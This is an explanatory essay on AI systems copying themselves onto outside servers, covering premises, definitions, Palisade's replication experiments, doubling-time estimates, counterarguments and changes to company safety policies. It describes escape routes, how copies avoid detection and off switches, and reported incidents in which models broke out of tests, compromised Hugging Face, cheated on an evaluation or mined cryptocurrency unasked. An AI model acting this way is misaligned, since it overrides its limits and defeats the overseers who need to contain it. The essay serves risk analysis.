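# AI systems copying themselves onto outside servers: the threat model and how fast it could happen

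## The scenario and what it assumes

AI self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. In the scenario that worries researchers, a highly capable AI also plans its own escape, gains footholds (lasting access without the owner's consent) on servers its developer does not control, and runs copies of itself there. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) raise a practical concern in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which is that disabling one copy would not contain such a system, because every copy has to be disabled. Researchers disagree about whether this scenario would happen and how fast.

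*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published in April 2025, includes a short version of the scenario. In the entry dated January 2027, the safety team at a fictional company, OpenBrain, finds that if its new model, Agent-2, "somehow escaped from the company" and wanted to survive and replicate, it might be able to. It could plan and carry out break-ins at AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection, and use that "secure base" to pursue whatever other goals it had.

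The claim supposes both that Agent-2 escapes and that it wants to copy itself. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that how effectively it would pursue its goals from that base "as weeks roll by is unknown and in doubt", and that the results show only what the model can do, not whether it would "want" to do it. In the story, OpenBrain then keeps Agent-2 in-house, and Chinese spies steal the model a month later.

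*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from publicly available information, describes a slower version of this scenario. In it, a model inside a large laboratory spends several weeks obtaining extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, and copies itself to outside cloud servers. By the time researchers notice the unusual computing use and try to isolate the model, several copies are already running.

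### What would have to be copied

A modern AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that Agent-2 takes up about three terabytes. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which Air and colleagues used in their experiments, is much smaller, at about 119 gigabytes. Qwen is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run it, whereas companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access.

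Besides the file, running a trained model to produce output (inference) requires suitable chips with enough memory to hold the weights. An ordinary office computer is not enough for a large model. Air and colleagues ran the 119-gigabyte model on two data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

A model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to software that lets it act on a computer over many steps. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call this software scaffolding; other researchers call it a harness. It sends the model a description of its goal and the kinds of action available, and the model writes its next action. The software carries out that action, adds the result to the text, and sends all of it back to the model for the next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus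 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes little or no human oversight in its definition of an agent.

An agent therefore has three parts: the weights, the scaffolding, and the prompt, the text that gives it its goal. These parts can be in different places. For example, the scaffolding can run on a rented server in one country and send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay in a company's data centre in another. Much of the confusion about whether an AI has "copied itself" comes from not specifying which parts were copied.

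### Seven premises

The scenario ends badly only if seven conditions hold. Some concern capability, which is what an AI can do if it tries. Others concern propensity, which is whether it tries without being told to. The rest concern the world outside the AI, namely how well people defend their machines and how many suitable machines there are.

| Premise | What it depends on | Its status in the Agent-2 passage |
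|---|---|---|
| The AI tries | Propensity | Supposed |
| A copy of its weights gets out, or is available elsewhere | Capability, against the developer's defences | Supposed |
| It gains a foothold on an outside machine | Capability, against the owner's defences | Put forward as possible |
| The machine can run it | Size of the model and the world's stock of chips | Taken for granted |
| The copy works and can copy again | Capability | Put forward as possible |
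| Copies appear faster than people remove them | Capability, against everyone's defences | Avoiding detection put forward as possible; growth not discussed |
| The result does serious harm | Capability, propensity and defences together | In doubt |

The scenario assumes that the AI can get a copy of its own weights, which is harder if the developer guards them. In that case, the AI has to get a terabyte or more past people whose job is to stop it, or someone else has to steal the file. If the weights are open, the AI can download them. In a minority of the successful runs that Air and colleagues observed, the agent downloaded the weights from a public repository instead of transferring them from the machine it was on, although nobody had suggested this.

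The premise about working copies also covers two different abilities, running and making further copies. A population grows only if the copies make copies. Air and colleagues score the two separately. They count a run as replication once the new copy responds to requests. Chain replication is a stricter test that requires the new copy to make another.

The threat model has to assess harm separately, because a large number of copies is not in itself a disaster. *RepliBench*, a set of tests for replication abilities, was released in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The accompanying assessment says the harm could range from "a minor annoyance", on the order of a malignant spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. Kinniment and colleagues consider more severe outcomes, asking what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish with years of running time. Their list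 includes earning money to pay for more copies, training better successors, and running blackmail or fraud in volumes that no human gang could manage.

If each premise had an 80% chance of holding given that the ones above it held, all seven would hold about 21% of the time. The 80% figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a scenario can look plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole. Two things weaken this argument. A more capable AI would improve its odds on several premises at once, so progress on one is usually a sign of progress on others. The premises also differ in how often they have to come true. The weights have to leave the developer's systems only once, whether the AI, a thief or the developer itself lets them out. Footholds, suitable hardware and a working installation have to come together again for every new copy, although an AI that fails on one machine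 loses little and can try another.

The same structure limits what tests can prove. The AI Security Institute breaks replication into component tasks and states that a model that cannot do them probably cannot replicate. Success on every task is weaker evidence that a model can replicate, because it might still fail to combine them.

Tests of this kind also tend to deliberately leave out how likely an AI is to try to copy itself. Kinniment and colleagues had human overseers override the models' refusals because they wanted to measure ability, and Air and colleagues instructed their agents to replicate. A high score in either study is evidence about what would happen if an AI tried.

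### Neighbouring ideas

Several other events resemble this scenario, and news coverage easily runs them together. They differ in which premises they need.

Self-exfiltration is when an AI moves its own weights out of its developer's systems. This doesn't always lead to replication, because the weights may end up on a disk where nothing ever runs them. An AI can also replicate without self-exfiltrating if its weights were already public or stolen. Breaking out of a test is not necessarily self-exfiltration either. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models moved across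 systems and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Agents can do all of this while their weights stay in place, because the machines running the weights only have to answer requests. Whether the weights had also moved was a separate question. Discussion in a LessWrong thread titled *But have the weights left the server* focused on how far companies separate the machines that store weights from the machines an agent can reach.

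Autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, is the wider ability to copy oneself, obtain resources and adapt to obstacles without human control. The term comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Kinniment and colleagues, who worked there, divide it into four abilities. The system can make money; turn money or other resources into computing power; install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems and improve itself; and recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another. The agents they tested in 2023 were far from having these abilities. They deliberately left escape from the developer off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked, in which case a model's inability to steal its own weights would not be reassuring.

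Other definitions of ARA differ. The AI Security Institute also lists four abilities, but one of them is obtaining the weights. The other three are setting up on new machines, obtaining resources, and keeping access to those machines while evading human control. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, treat self-replication as one essential step within ARA. They note that Anthropic has put more emphasis on offensive abilities (exploiting software flaws and deceiving people), alongside gathering resources and surviving on its own when no human steps in to stop it. Two laboratories can therefore both report that a model is "not capable of ARA" after testing rather different things.

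A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human action. Worms have existed for decades, and they show that uncontrolled copying does not require intelligence. An ordinary worm is small, runs on almost any machine of the right type, and has a fixed set of attack methods. A self-replicating AI is enormous and needs particular hardware, but it can study an unfamiliar system and work out what to do, so closing one security hole does not necessarily stop it.

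People could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose, as criminals and states now release ordinary malware. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate threat model from an AI that acts on its own initiative. A human operator supplies the motive and can supply the weights, so the two premises that *AI 2027* simply assumes are met from the start. The remaining premises concern footholds, hardware, working copies and removal. Evidence on these four is relevant to both threat models, while evidence about what AIs want is relevant only to an AI acting on its own initiative.

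The last related scenario is an AI that runs unapproved copies of itself inside its own company. METR calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside those companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Such an AI avoids the hardest parts of copying itself to outside servers, because it need not move its weights past the company's perimeter and the company already has plenty of suitable chips. But the company also owns every machine involved and can turn them all off. Anthropic, in its risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, lists self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal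 deployment as separate pathways to harm. One can still follow the other, as in the *Signals in the Noise* story, where the model gathers computing power inside the laboratory before it leaves.

### Three borderline cases

The definitions matter because there is so little evidence that one generous reading of it could change the conclusion. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded the published evidence on eight properties that an AI might need to escape human control, for systems available up to mid-2025. Their evidence on autonomous replication consisted of two studies with conflicting results, and they rated it "speculative". The rating describes the quality of the studies, not the probability that an AI will replicate autonomously.

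A model that copies its weights to another folder on the same machine has only duplicated a file. Nothing new is running, and shutting down the machine stops everything. This is neither self-replication nor self-exfiltration, though if nobody asked for the copy, it may be a useful sign of propensity. Running the second copy would come closer, but both copies would still share one power supply and one administrator. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, excludes the bare file copy because it requires that the copy function and run, and that the replication persist and occur across different computing contexts. If the model set up its copy on a second server in the same company, that would be self-replication but not self-exfiltration.

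The next case, which has happened in tests, is an agent that installs a different model to act for it. Air and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cannot transfer their own weights because they have no access to them. The researchers gave them the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B to install instead. Opus 4.6 broke into the deliberately vulnerable target and left a responding copy of Qwen in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81%. This demonstrates intrusion and installation but not self-replication, because Opus 4.6 installed a different model.

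The distinction affects growth because when Opus installs Qwen in place of itself, the next generation has only Qwen's abilities. Qwen succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (19%) from the same starting position, so an 81% success rate can't be assumed for later generations. The substitute also inherits the instructions Opus passes on, but none of the dispositions Opus acquired in training. Substitution would therefore do little for an AI that wanted to preserve its own character, though it might satisfy one that only wanted a task to continue. Air and colleagues mention model substitution as one way a rogue system could reduce the hardware it needs, and it makes little difference to someone cleaning up infected servers which model's weights are on them. It makes sense to count such cases as evidence about footholds and installation, but not as cases of AIs copying themselves.

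In the remaining case, the instructions spread but the model stays where it is. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework. About 50 kilobytes of text files distinguish one such agent from another. An agent can copy those files to a new server and start the framework there, while the model continues to run on the servers of whichever company sells access to it. The post estimates that an agent, even with its accumulated notes, would be at most a millionth the size of a weights file and would take about a second to upload on a slow home connection. One terabyte would take more than nine days on the same connection.

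Under the definitions used here, this is replication of an agent's scaffolding and prompt, not of an AI model. The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* had already included a similar case, labelled "API only". This kind of replication doesn't require the agent to obtain model weights and requires almost no hardware, so the post's author expects it to arrive sooner than the full version. The company providing the model can still refuse to answer the agent's requests, but this safeguard holds only while the agent depends on a few providers, because the same text files can be used with another company's model or an open-weight one. The author compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, costly but no threat to civilisation, and regards true weight replication as much more dangerous.

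### Two meanings of "how fast"

"How fast" can mean how soon an AI will be able to copy itself onto outside servers, or how quickly the copies would multiply once a capable AI started. The first depends on progress in AI research and is a matter of months or years. The second is a matter of hours, days or weeks. It is usually measured by the doubling time, which is how long the number of running copies takes to double.

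Air and colleagues' experiments measured how quickly models are getting better at copying themselves and, separately, how quickly copies could appear. On their test, the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Palisade Research, the group behind the study, also built a simulator that combines the measured times and success rates with an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, it produced 13,000 copies of Opus in twelve hours, which is a doubling time of about 53 minutes from a single starting copy. The researchers present this as an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

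The date when AI systems become able to copy themselves does not determine how fast the copies would spread. If the ability arrives early, copies might still spread slowly because few machines can run them or because owners keep finding and wiping them. If it arrives late, when far more suitable chips are available, copies might spread quickly from the first day. The two are partly related, since a model that succeeds more often per attempt will also multiply faster where targets exist. When Kokotajlo and colleagues dated the Agent-2 passage January 2027, they were forecasting when the ability would exist, not what would happen in the weeks after an escape.

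## The view that copies would spread quickly and could not be recalled

Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and co-wrote the study by Air and colleagues, told the Guardian that "we're rapidly approaching the point" at which "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He reasoned that such an AI could get its own weights out and copy itself "to thousands of computers around the world". Landymore quotes his statement in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*.

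Proponents of this view argue that copies would spread quickly because software can be copied without loss, each copy can make more, and copies work in parallel and faster than human responders. They also argue that people could not recall the copies because the machines would be in many countries under many owners, and no single switch turns off copies running in unknown places.

Someone can accept one claim without the other. Researchers at Anthropic expect fairly slow growth but think the copies would be very hard to remove. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, makes a weaker claim than either and gives no rate of growth.

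### Compounding growth

Training a leading AI model takes months and many chips. Copying the finished file takes far less, and the copy is identical. A human expert can't be copied, and a replacement has to learn the job from the beginning. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the replicas mostly kept the original's ability to break into new targets and make further copies. Fewer of the later attempts succeeded from start to finish, but they also faced different vulnerabilities, so the copies were not necessarily worse.

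Later copies might do better than the first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes tests in which small models left notes for later copies. The first generation set up a working model 45% of the time, and the best later generation did so 84% of the time.

*Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on how groups of AI systems might grow, counts a new unit only when it is active and can help to add more. Copying weights or acquiring computing power does not count unless it produces such a unit. The argument that growth would compound depends on this strict definition.

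Suppose making a copy takes an hour. If only the original makes copies, 25 instances are running after a day, including the original. If every copy also makes one each hour, the number doubles every hour and reaches about 16.8 million after a day. Real growth would slow long before that as suitable machines ran out, but the example shows why people who hold this view worry about the first hours, when the numbers are small and look harmless.

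Compounding also limits the effect of a single clean-up. If responders wipe 99% of the copies and the rest keep doubling at the same rate, the population returns to its old size in fewer than seven doublings. That takes less than seven hours if the copies double every hour, and about 20 days if they double every three days.

Many copies can also make up for an unreliable method of attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers released an AI-driven worm from one machine into an isolated virtual network of varied machines. Individual break-in attempts were "fundamentally fragile", but the worm had no single point of failure, and its copies kept returning to difficult targets until an attack worked. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts would succeed about 88% of the time. Attempts by copies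 of the same model are not fully independent, though, because a defence that stops one copy may stop all of them.

Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication took with the median of 10 days that businesses take to detect an intrusion, a figure from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. In 10 days, an AI that needs an hour per copy could make 240 copies one after another, even if none of them copied itself. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because the 10 days cover intrusions in general. Air and colleagues acknowledge that moving a file of more than 100 gigabytes and keeping expensive chips busy produces signals that defenders can look for, although both also happen routinely in companies that work with AI.

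### Hours or days

People who think copies could not be recalled disagree about how fast the copies would multiply. Palisade's simulator gave a doubling time of just under an hour, which the group presents as an upper limit on speed. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic expect a doubling time of days. They consider a different kind of spread, in which small models run on cheap household devices such as Android TV boxes instead of data-centre chips.

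If the number of copies doubles every hour, a single copy becomes about a thousand in ten hours, before many organisations would have met to discuss it. If the number doubles every three days, one copy becomes about five in a week and about a thousand in a month. That would give responders time to study the AI, warn owners and repair the flaws it was using. Zhou and Freeman still think a slow replicator would be hard to shut down, because it has no central point that anyone could switch off.

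### No single off switch

Today a company that sells access to a model can stop it by turning off the machines that run it. Nolan notes that the largest models have to run in data centres, which makes it easier for their developers to monitor them and shut them down. In *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish accepts that nobody is about to lose control of current models that resist shutdown in tests, because the user can cut off their access or the developer can shut them down.

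This remedy no longer works once the copies carry their own weights. The replicas that Air and colleagues observed ran the model on the machine they had just taken over and needed nothing from outside after the transfer. No company controls where an open-weight model runs. Air and colleagues describe the result as a growing population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down".

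In the interview, Ladish recalls the comedian Jon Stewart asking how dangerous something can be if you can kill it by unplugging its brain. Ladish answers that if an AI is superhuman at hacking, people may not know where its brain is, or it may be in a million computers. Stopping it might mean shutting down every computer on the internet, or the internet itself. He calls this "not impossible" but "pretty terrifying". This claim is weaker than his statement to the Guardian and easier to defend. People could still stop the AI, but doing so would be so disruptive that they might hesitate for a long time, and the AI would keep spreading in the meantime.

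Copies are harder to recall once they cross borders. Air and colleagues rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and started the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian one with a single prompt. It copied itself to the other three in turn, taking 2 hours and 41 minutes in total, with no human help. According to The Decoder, Palisade found that the agent crossed borders as easily as it moved between machines in one region, but says that anyone trying to shut it down would face "a jurisdictional nightmare". An investigator in Finland has no authority to seize a server in India, so each removal could require cooperation from a different owner and sometimes a different government.

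The researchers had built a flaw into each of the three target machines and pointed the agent from each one to the next. The experiment therefore shows that distance and borders are no technical obstacle, but not that an AI could find suitable machines abroad by itself.

Given the lack of an off switch, Anthropic advises people to harden systems so that replicators have difficulty spreading, but also to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

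### What a superhuman system would add

Ordinary computer worms already make perfect copies of themselves, spread across borders and have no off switch. They have caused expensive damage, but none has caused humans to lose control of the world. A self-replicating AI would be much more dangerous only if it had some property that ordinary worms lack.

One argument for this view is that an AI can adapt to unfamiliar systems, so it does not depend on a fixed set of flaws that owners can repair. In Palisade's chain of copies across three continents, the model received the same prompt at every stage and found a different vulnerability each time. Zhou and Freeman found similar adaptability in setting up a model after a break-in. A small model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

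A more capable system might also be able to use more kinds of machine. Ladish compares this to early humans learning to cook. Fire let them eat many things they could not digest before, and a smarter AI might similarly run on hardware that is useless to today's models, perhaps by making a smaller version of itself or by spreading its work over several weak machines. He sums up the idea as "all compute is food", where "compute" means computing power. On this view, the supply of suitable machines grows with the AI's ability.

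The other claimed advantage is planning, which *AI 2027* also attributes to Agent-2. Ladish told The Cognitive Revolution that a rogue AI might not need to be on many computers. A few thousand copies running where nobody monitors their reasoning might be enough to coordinate and plan, possibly to take over one of the AI companies, which have most of the computing power. An AI that planned like this might choose to grow slowly, and in that case the number of copies would be a poor measure of the danger.

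Ladish does not think hacking skill is enough for this. As long as humans are better at strategy and coordination, he expects AI worms to take over some poorly secured systems but few well-secured ones, because the defenders will have capable AI agents too. He expects this to change only when AI surpasses humans at strategy. The strongest version of the argument therefore concerns systems that nobody has yet been able to test. The experiments with existing models support the claim about unfamiliar systems fairly directly, but they provide little evidence about what a superhuman planner would do.

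### What the argument depends on

How quickly copies would spread depends on how many machines could run them, how often an attempt succeeds, and how soon people remove the copies, so they might spread slowly even if software copies perfectly and no off switch exists.

Ladish calls the shortage of machines "a significant limitation". Most computers an AI might break into lack a chip that could run it. He estimates that a few million computers, out of billions, have one, and thinks finding them would be somewhat difficult but perhaps not very. Air and colleagues are more cautious. They did not test whether a model could find such machines, and they say that finding servers that have the right chips and are reachable and vulnerable is "likely the primary bottleneck".

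Defenders of *AI 2027* have a reply to the objection that only a few servers could hold a model as large as Agent-2. In the story, OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power and could run roughly a million copies. All the AI chips in the world could therefore run between six and seven million copies, and a great many organisations have enough computing power to run one. However, most of those chips are already busy, and the companies that own the largest groups of them have strong reasons to guard them, so fewer would be within an AI's reach.

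If a copy can fail without consequence and try again, a low success rate only slows the spread. But if failed attempts raise alarms, a low rate could end the spread, because defenders would learn about the AI faster than it gained machines. Palisade measured its success rates on targets with no defensive layers, so they are weak evidence of how often real attempts would fail or who would notice.

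Even if every copy is perfect and no one can shut them all down at once, the number of copies keeps growing only if the average copy makes more than one further working copy before someone removes it. If a thousand copies leave an average of 1.2 successors each, there will be about 6,200 after ten rounds of copying. If they leave an average of 0.8, only about 107 will remain.

Whether the population of copies grows or dies out could depend on its size. *Ecology of AI Agents* allows copies to work together to add another, and its subtitle states that collaboration creates "a population threshold for takeoff". If several copies must work together to capture a well-defended machine, a small group might die out in conditions where a larger one would grow. Removing copies early would then do far more good than removing the same number later.

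## The views that spread would be slow or small, or is not the main danger

People who worry less about copies on outside servers hold three views, which news reports often conflate. Some think real networks would stop the copies, because a large model is hard to move unnoticed and hard to run. Others think criminals and governments will release self-replicating AI on purpose well before an AI spreads on its own initiative. Still others take seriously the risk of an AI with its own aims, but expect the danger to come from unapproved copies inside an AI company.

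Someone could hold all three views, but only the claim about networks implies that copies would spread slowly or not at all. A person who worries mainly about criminals can believe that an AI worm would spread very fast, and a person who worries mainly about AI companies may have no opinion on how fast copies would spread outside those companies.

### Whether real networks would stop it

After Palisade published its study in May 2026, several specialists doubted that the results would apply to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity whom Landymore quotes, objected that copying a model would be too easy to detect, because it would mean sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network after every break-in.

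Transfer times support his view. At one gigabit per second, the 119-gigabyte Qwen model takes about 16 minutes to send. A three-terabyte model, the size that Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine for Agent-2, would take almost seven hours. An ordinary worm is so small that it would take almost no time. If more capable models remain larger, defenders will have more time to catch the more dangerous ones.

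O'Reilly also thought the targets were too easy. He said researchers often test AI in environments "like soft jelly", and noted that Palisade had planted the flaws for the models to find. He still valued the research, and thought it was probably the first time an AI model had exploited flaws to copy itself onto a new server. But he expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company with "even a medium level of monitoring".

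Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many computing resources to run.

Air and colleagues concede much of this in their paper. Their targets had no defensive layers, and each had a single, easily exploited flaw. The targets also kept login details where real web applications rarely store them, so a real attacker would usually need further steps to take control of the machine. The researchers reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in.

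In their tests, Claude Opus 4.6 took full control of the target in 35 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, and in 29 of those 35 (83%) it went on to leave a responding copy of Qwen. The targets' easy flaws inflate the break-in rate more than the success rate of the copying that followed, although a well-monitored network could interrupt the copying too. If better defences cut successful break-ins to one in 20 and changed nothing else, the overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 4%.

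Air and colleagues respond to the objection about noise by arguing that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI. If they are, the objections about noise and hardware partly undercut each other. A sudden transfer of 119 gigabytes would stand out on an ordinary office network, but few computers there could run the copy anyway. The machines that could run it are mostly in places where engineers move models around all the time. An AI looking for suitable hardware would therefore tend to target the machines where its traffic would look least unusual, though the owners of expensive chips have their own reasons to watch how people use them.

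Air and colleagues consider finding suitable machines the likely main bottleneck. This objection is harder to answer, and Palisade does not really try. Its researchers expect that searching for targets at scale would take better scaffolding than theirs, and they accept that only a small fraction of internet-facing servers have suitable chips. They argue that capable models are getting smaller and more organisations are installing the chips.

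The two sides disagree less about the present than the headlines suggest. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, described the system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached", but also said that the speed of improvement was new. Watkins called the study a warning about where existing threats are heading.

The objection about easy targets has become weaker since May. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model, given suitable tools and access, can discover flaws that nobody knew about in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it step by step. OpenAI's models also broke into a real company, Hugging Face, in July. Neither case involved a model copying itself, but both make it hard to argue that the best models can only break into practice targets.

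A more careful version of the objection still holds. An AI might be capable enough to break into well-defended networks or small enough to spread, but not both. The models that can break in tend to need a lot of hardware, and their developers guard the weights. Models that anyone can download are easier to move but less capable.

The argument about networks holds only while small models stay well behind large ones, and the gap in Palisade's tests was already narrow in places. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single data-centre chip, succeeded in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, the same rate as GPT-5.4. Both were attacking easy targets, so the result does not show that small models can handle hard ones. The argument is a good reason to expect today's open-weight models to spread slowly, but a much weaker reason to expect the same of open-weight models in a few years.

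### Whether people would release it first

Watkins considers attackers using AI agents to speed up familiar kinds of attack more realistic in the near term than a frontier model "roaming the internet like a digital organism". Watkins also says self-replication is probably less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and the ordinary exploitation of software flaws.

The claim that criminals will use AI agents for ordinary crime is different from the claim that somebody will deliberately release an AI that replicates. Ordinary crime need not involve replication. A ransomware gang, for example, wants access to its victims' files, and it can get that without installing a language model on their machines. If only the first claim is true, self-replication is a distraction from a more common problem, but if the second is true, self-replication is dangerous regardless of the AI system's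 goals.

Air and colleagues take deliberate release seriously. Self-spreading malware is already routine, and they think criminals and state-aligned groups both have reasons to add AI to it. These attackers can use an open-weight model that runs on one or two chips, whereas a rogue frontier model might need specialised equipment even after its weights got out.

A person also supplies the motive, the part of the rogue-AI scenario with the least direct support. According to Air and colleagues, the AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though the measured ability to do it rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

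Training a model to refuse offers little protection against deliberate release. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of its first 124 runs (62%), but Air and colleagues found its refusals inconsistent. Developers can try to stop an AI from replicating on its own initiative by giving it better dispositions, but anyone who has the weights can remove its safety training by training the model further.

The case for expecting misuse first is therefore strong, but it is a weaker reason to worry less about rogue AI, because the earlier threat is not necessarily the larger one. Criminals usually want to make money and keep control of their tools, which limits what they release, and police can arrest them. An AI pursuing its own goals would have no operator to arrest and no reason to stop once it had made money.

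The two threats also overlap. If someone releases a worm that carries a capable model, the model makes its own decisions from then on, and the worm's author may be no more able to recall it than anyone else. That would be a loss of control even though a person released the worm deliberately.

Trouble can also start without a criminal or an AI that wants to escape. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models in the July incident were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking abilities. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Live Science mentions a milder case, reported by researchers linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

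In both cases, people gave an AI legitimate work and it went beyond the limits they had set. An AI could likewise copy itself because more copies would help with a task, without having any general goal of surviving. People who sort the possibilities into human misuse and rogue AI can easily overlook this possibility.

### Whether copies inside the company matter more

An AI inside its developer's systems has weights and suitable chips at hand, and may also be close to the tools the company uses to oversee its models. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI warned that models able to bypass isolation or monitoring could compromise its ability "to track and mitigate all other risks". On this view, the most serious damage could happen before any copy reached an outside server.

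The July incident illustrates the concern, because the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The broadest outside assessment is METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which judged that small rogue deployments were plausible in early 2026 but would not be highly robust. METR expected them to become substantially more robust within months.

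The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation. Before approving the release of their information, they could withdraw without public notice, and they could redact what they had shared. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to hold companies robustly to account.

The main reply is that a company controls its own machines. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after July the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

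OpenAI also introduced stricter monitoring, which aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is about an hour in total, compared with Mandiant's median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion. The 10 days include the time before anyone notices anything, while the hour starts only once the system detects something, but the difference is still very large.

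OpenAI estimates that monitored inference takes about 20% more computing power. A company under pressure to release models quickly therefore has a reason to apply monitoring narrowly, as OpenAI did before July.

Each copy inside a company could therefore do more damage than one outside, but outside copies would be harder to remove. Which danger is greater depends mostly on whether the company would notice an internal rogue deployment, because it could probably end one the same day it noticed. A company that missed one might also fail to notice the AI sending its weights outside, so better monitoring inside AI companies would reduce both risks.

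### How company policies changed

Doubts about self-replication have also influenced the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies once treated self-replication as an ability that could require stricter safeguards, but have since given it a smaller role.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In its early versions, a model that crossed a capability threshold required stronger protections, here the set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is similar. Its "tracked categories" can hold up a release, and since 2025 it has also had "research categories", which the company studies but does not use to decide whether to release a model. The table combines Air and colleagues' account of the changes with dates from the companies' own documents.

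| Date | Document | Place of self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's policy, version 1.0 | A trigger for ASL-3 safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's policy, version 2.0 | A "checkpoint" that does not by itself require ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Moved from a tracked to a research category |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No longer among the ASL-3 thresholds |

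Anthropic (2026) said that version 3.0 was meant to reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These are reasons for the rewrite as a whole, not specifically for the change on self-replication. The timing of that change is awkward because Anthropic released Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's later tests, in the same month.

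The practical effect may be smaller than the table suggests. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the protections it planned for ASL-3 in October 2024, including a rule that several people must approve access to model weights. That rule makes the weights harder for a human or an AI to take, whichever threshold triggered it. Version 3.0 also introduced regular reports on the risks of all the models Anthropic has deployed, so a risk dropped from the thresholds can still appear in a report, as self-exfiltration did in the report on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's notes on three later revisions, the last in May 2026, do not mention self-replication.

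Meanwhile, Anthropic gave more attention to whether a model could do AI research. In March 2025 it set two thresholds for this, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. These have not been easy to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold it was testing for, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Being hard to measure is therefore a poor reason to reject a threshold for self-replication in favor of these two, since researchers can at least partly test self-replication by seeing whether a copy runs.

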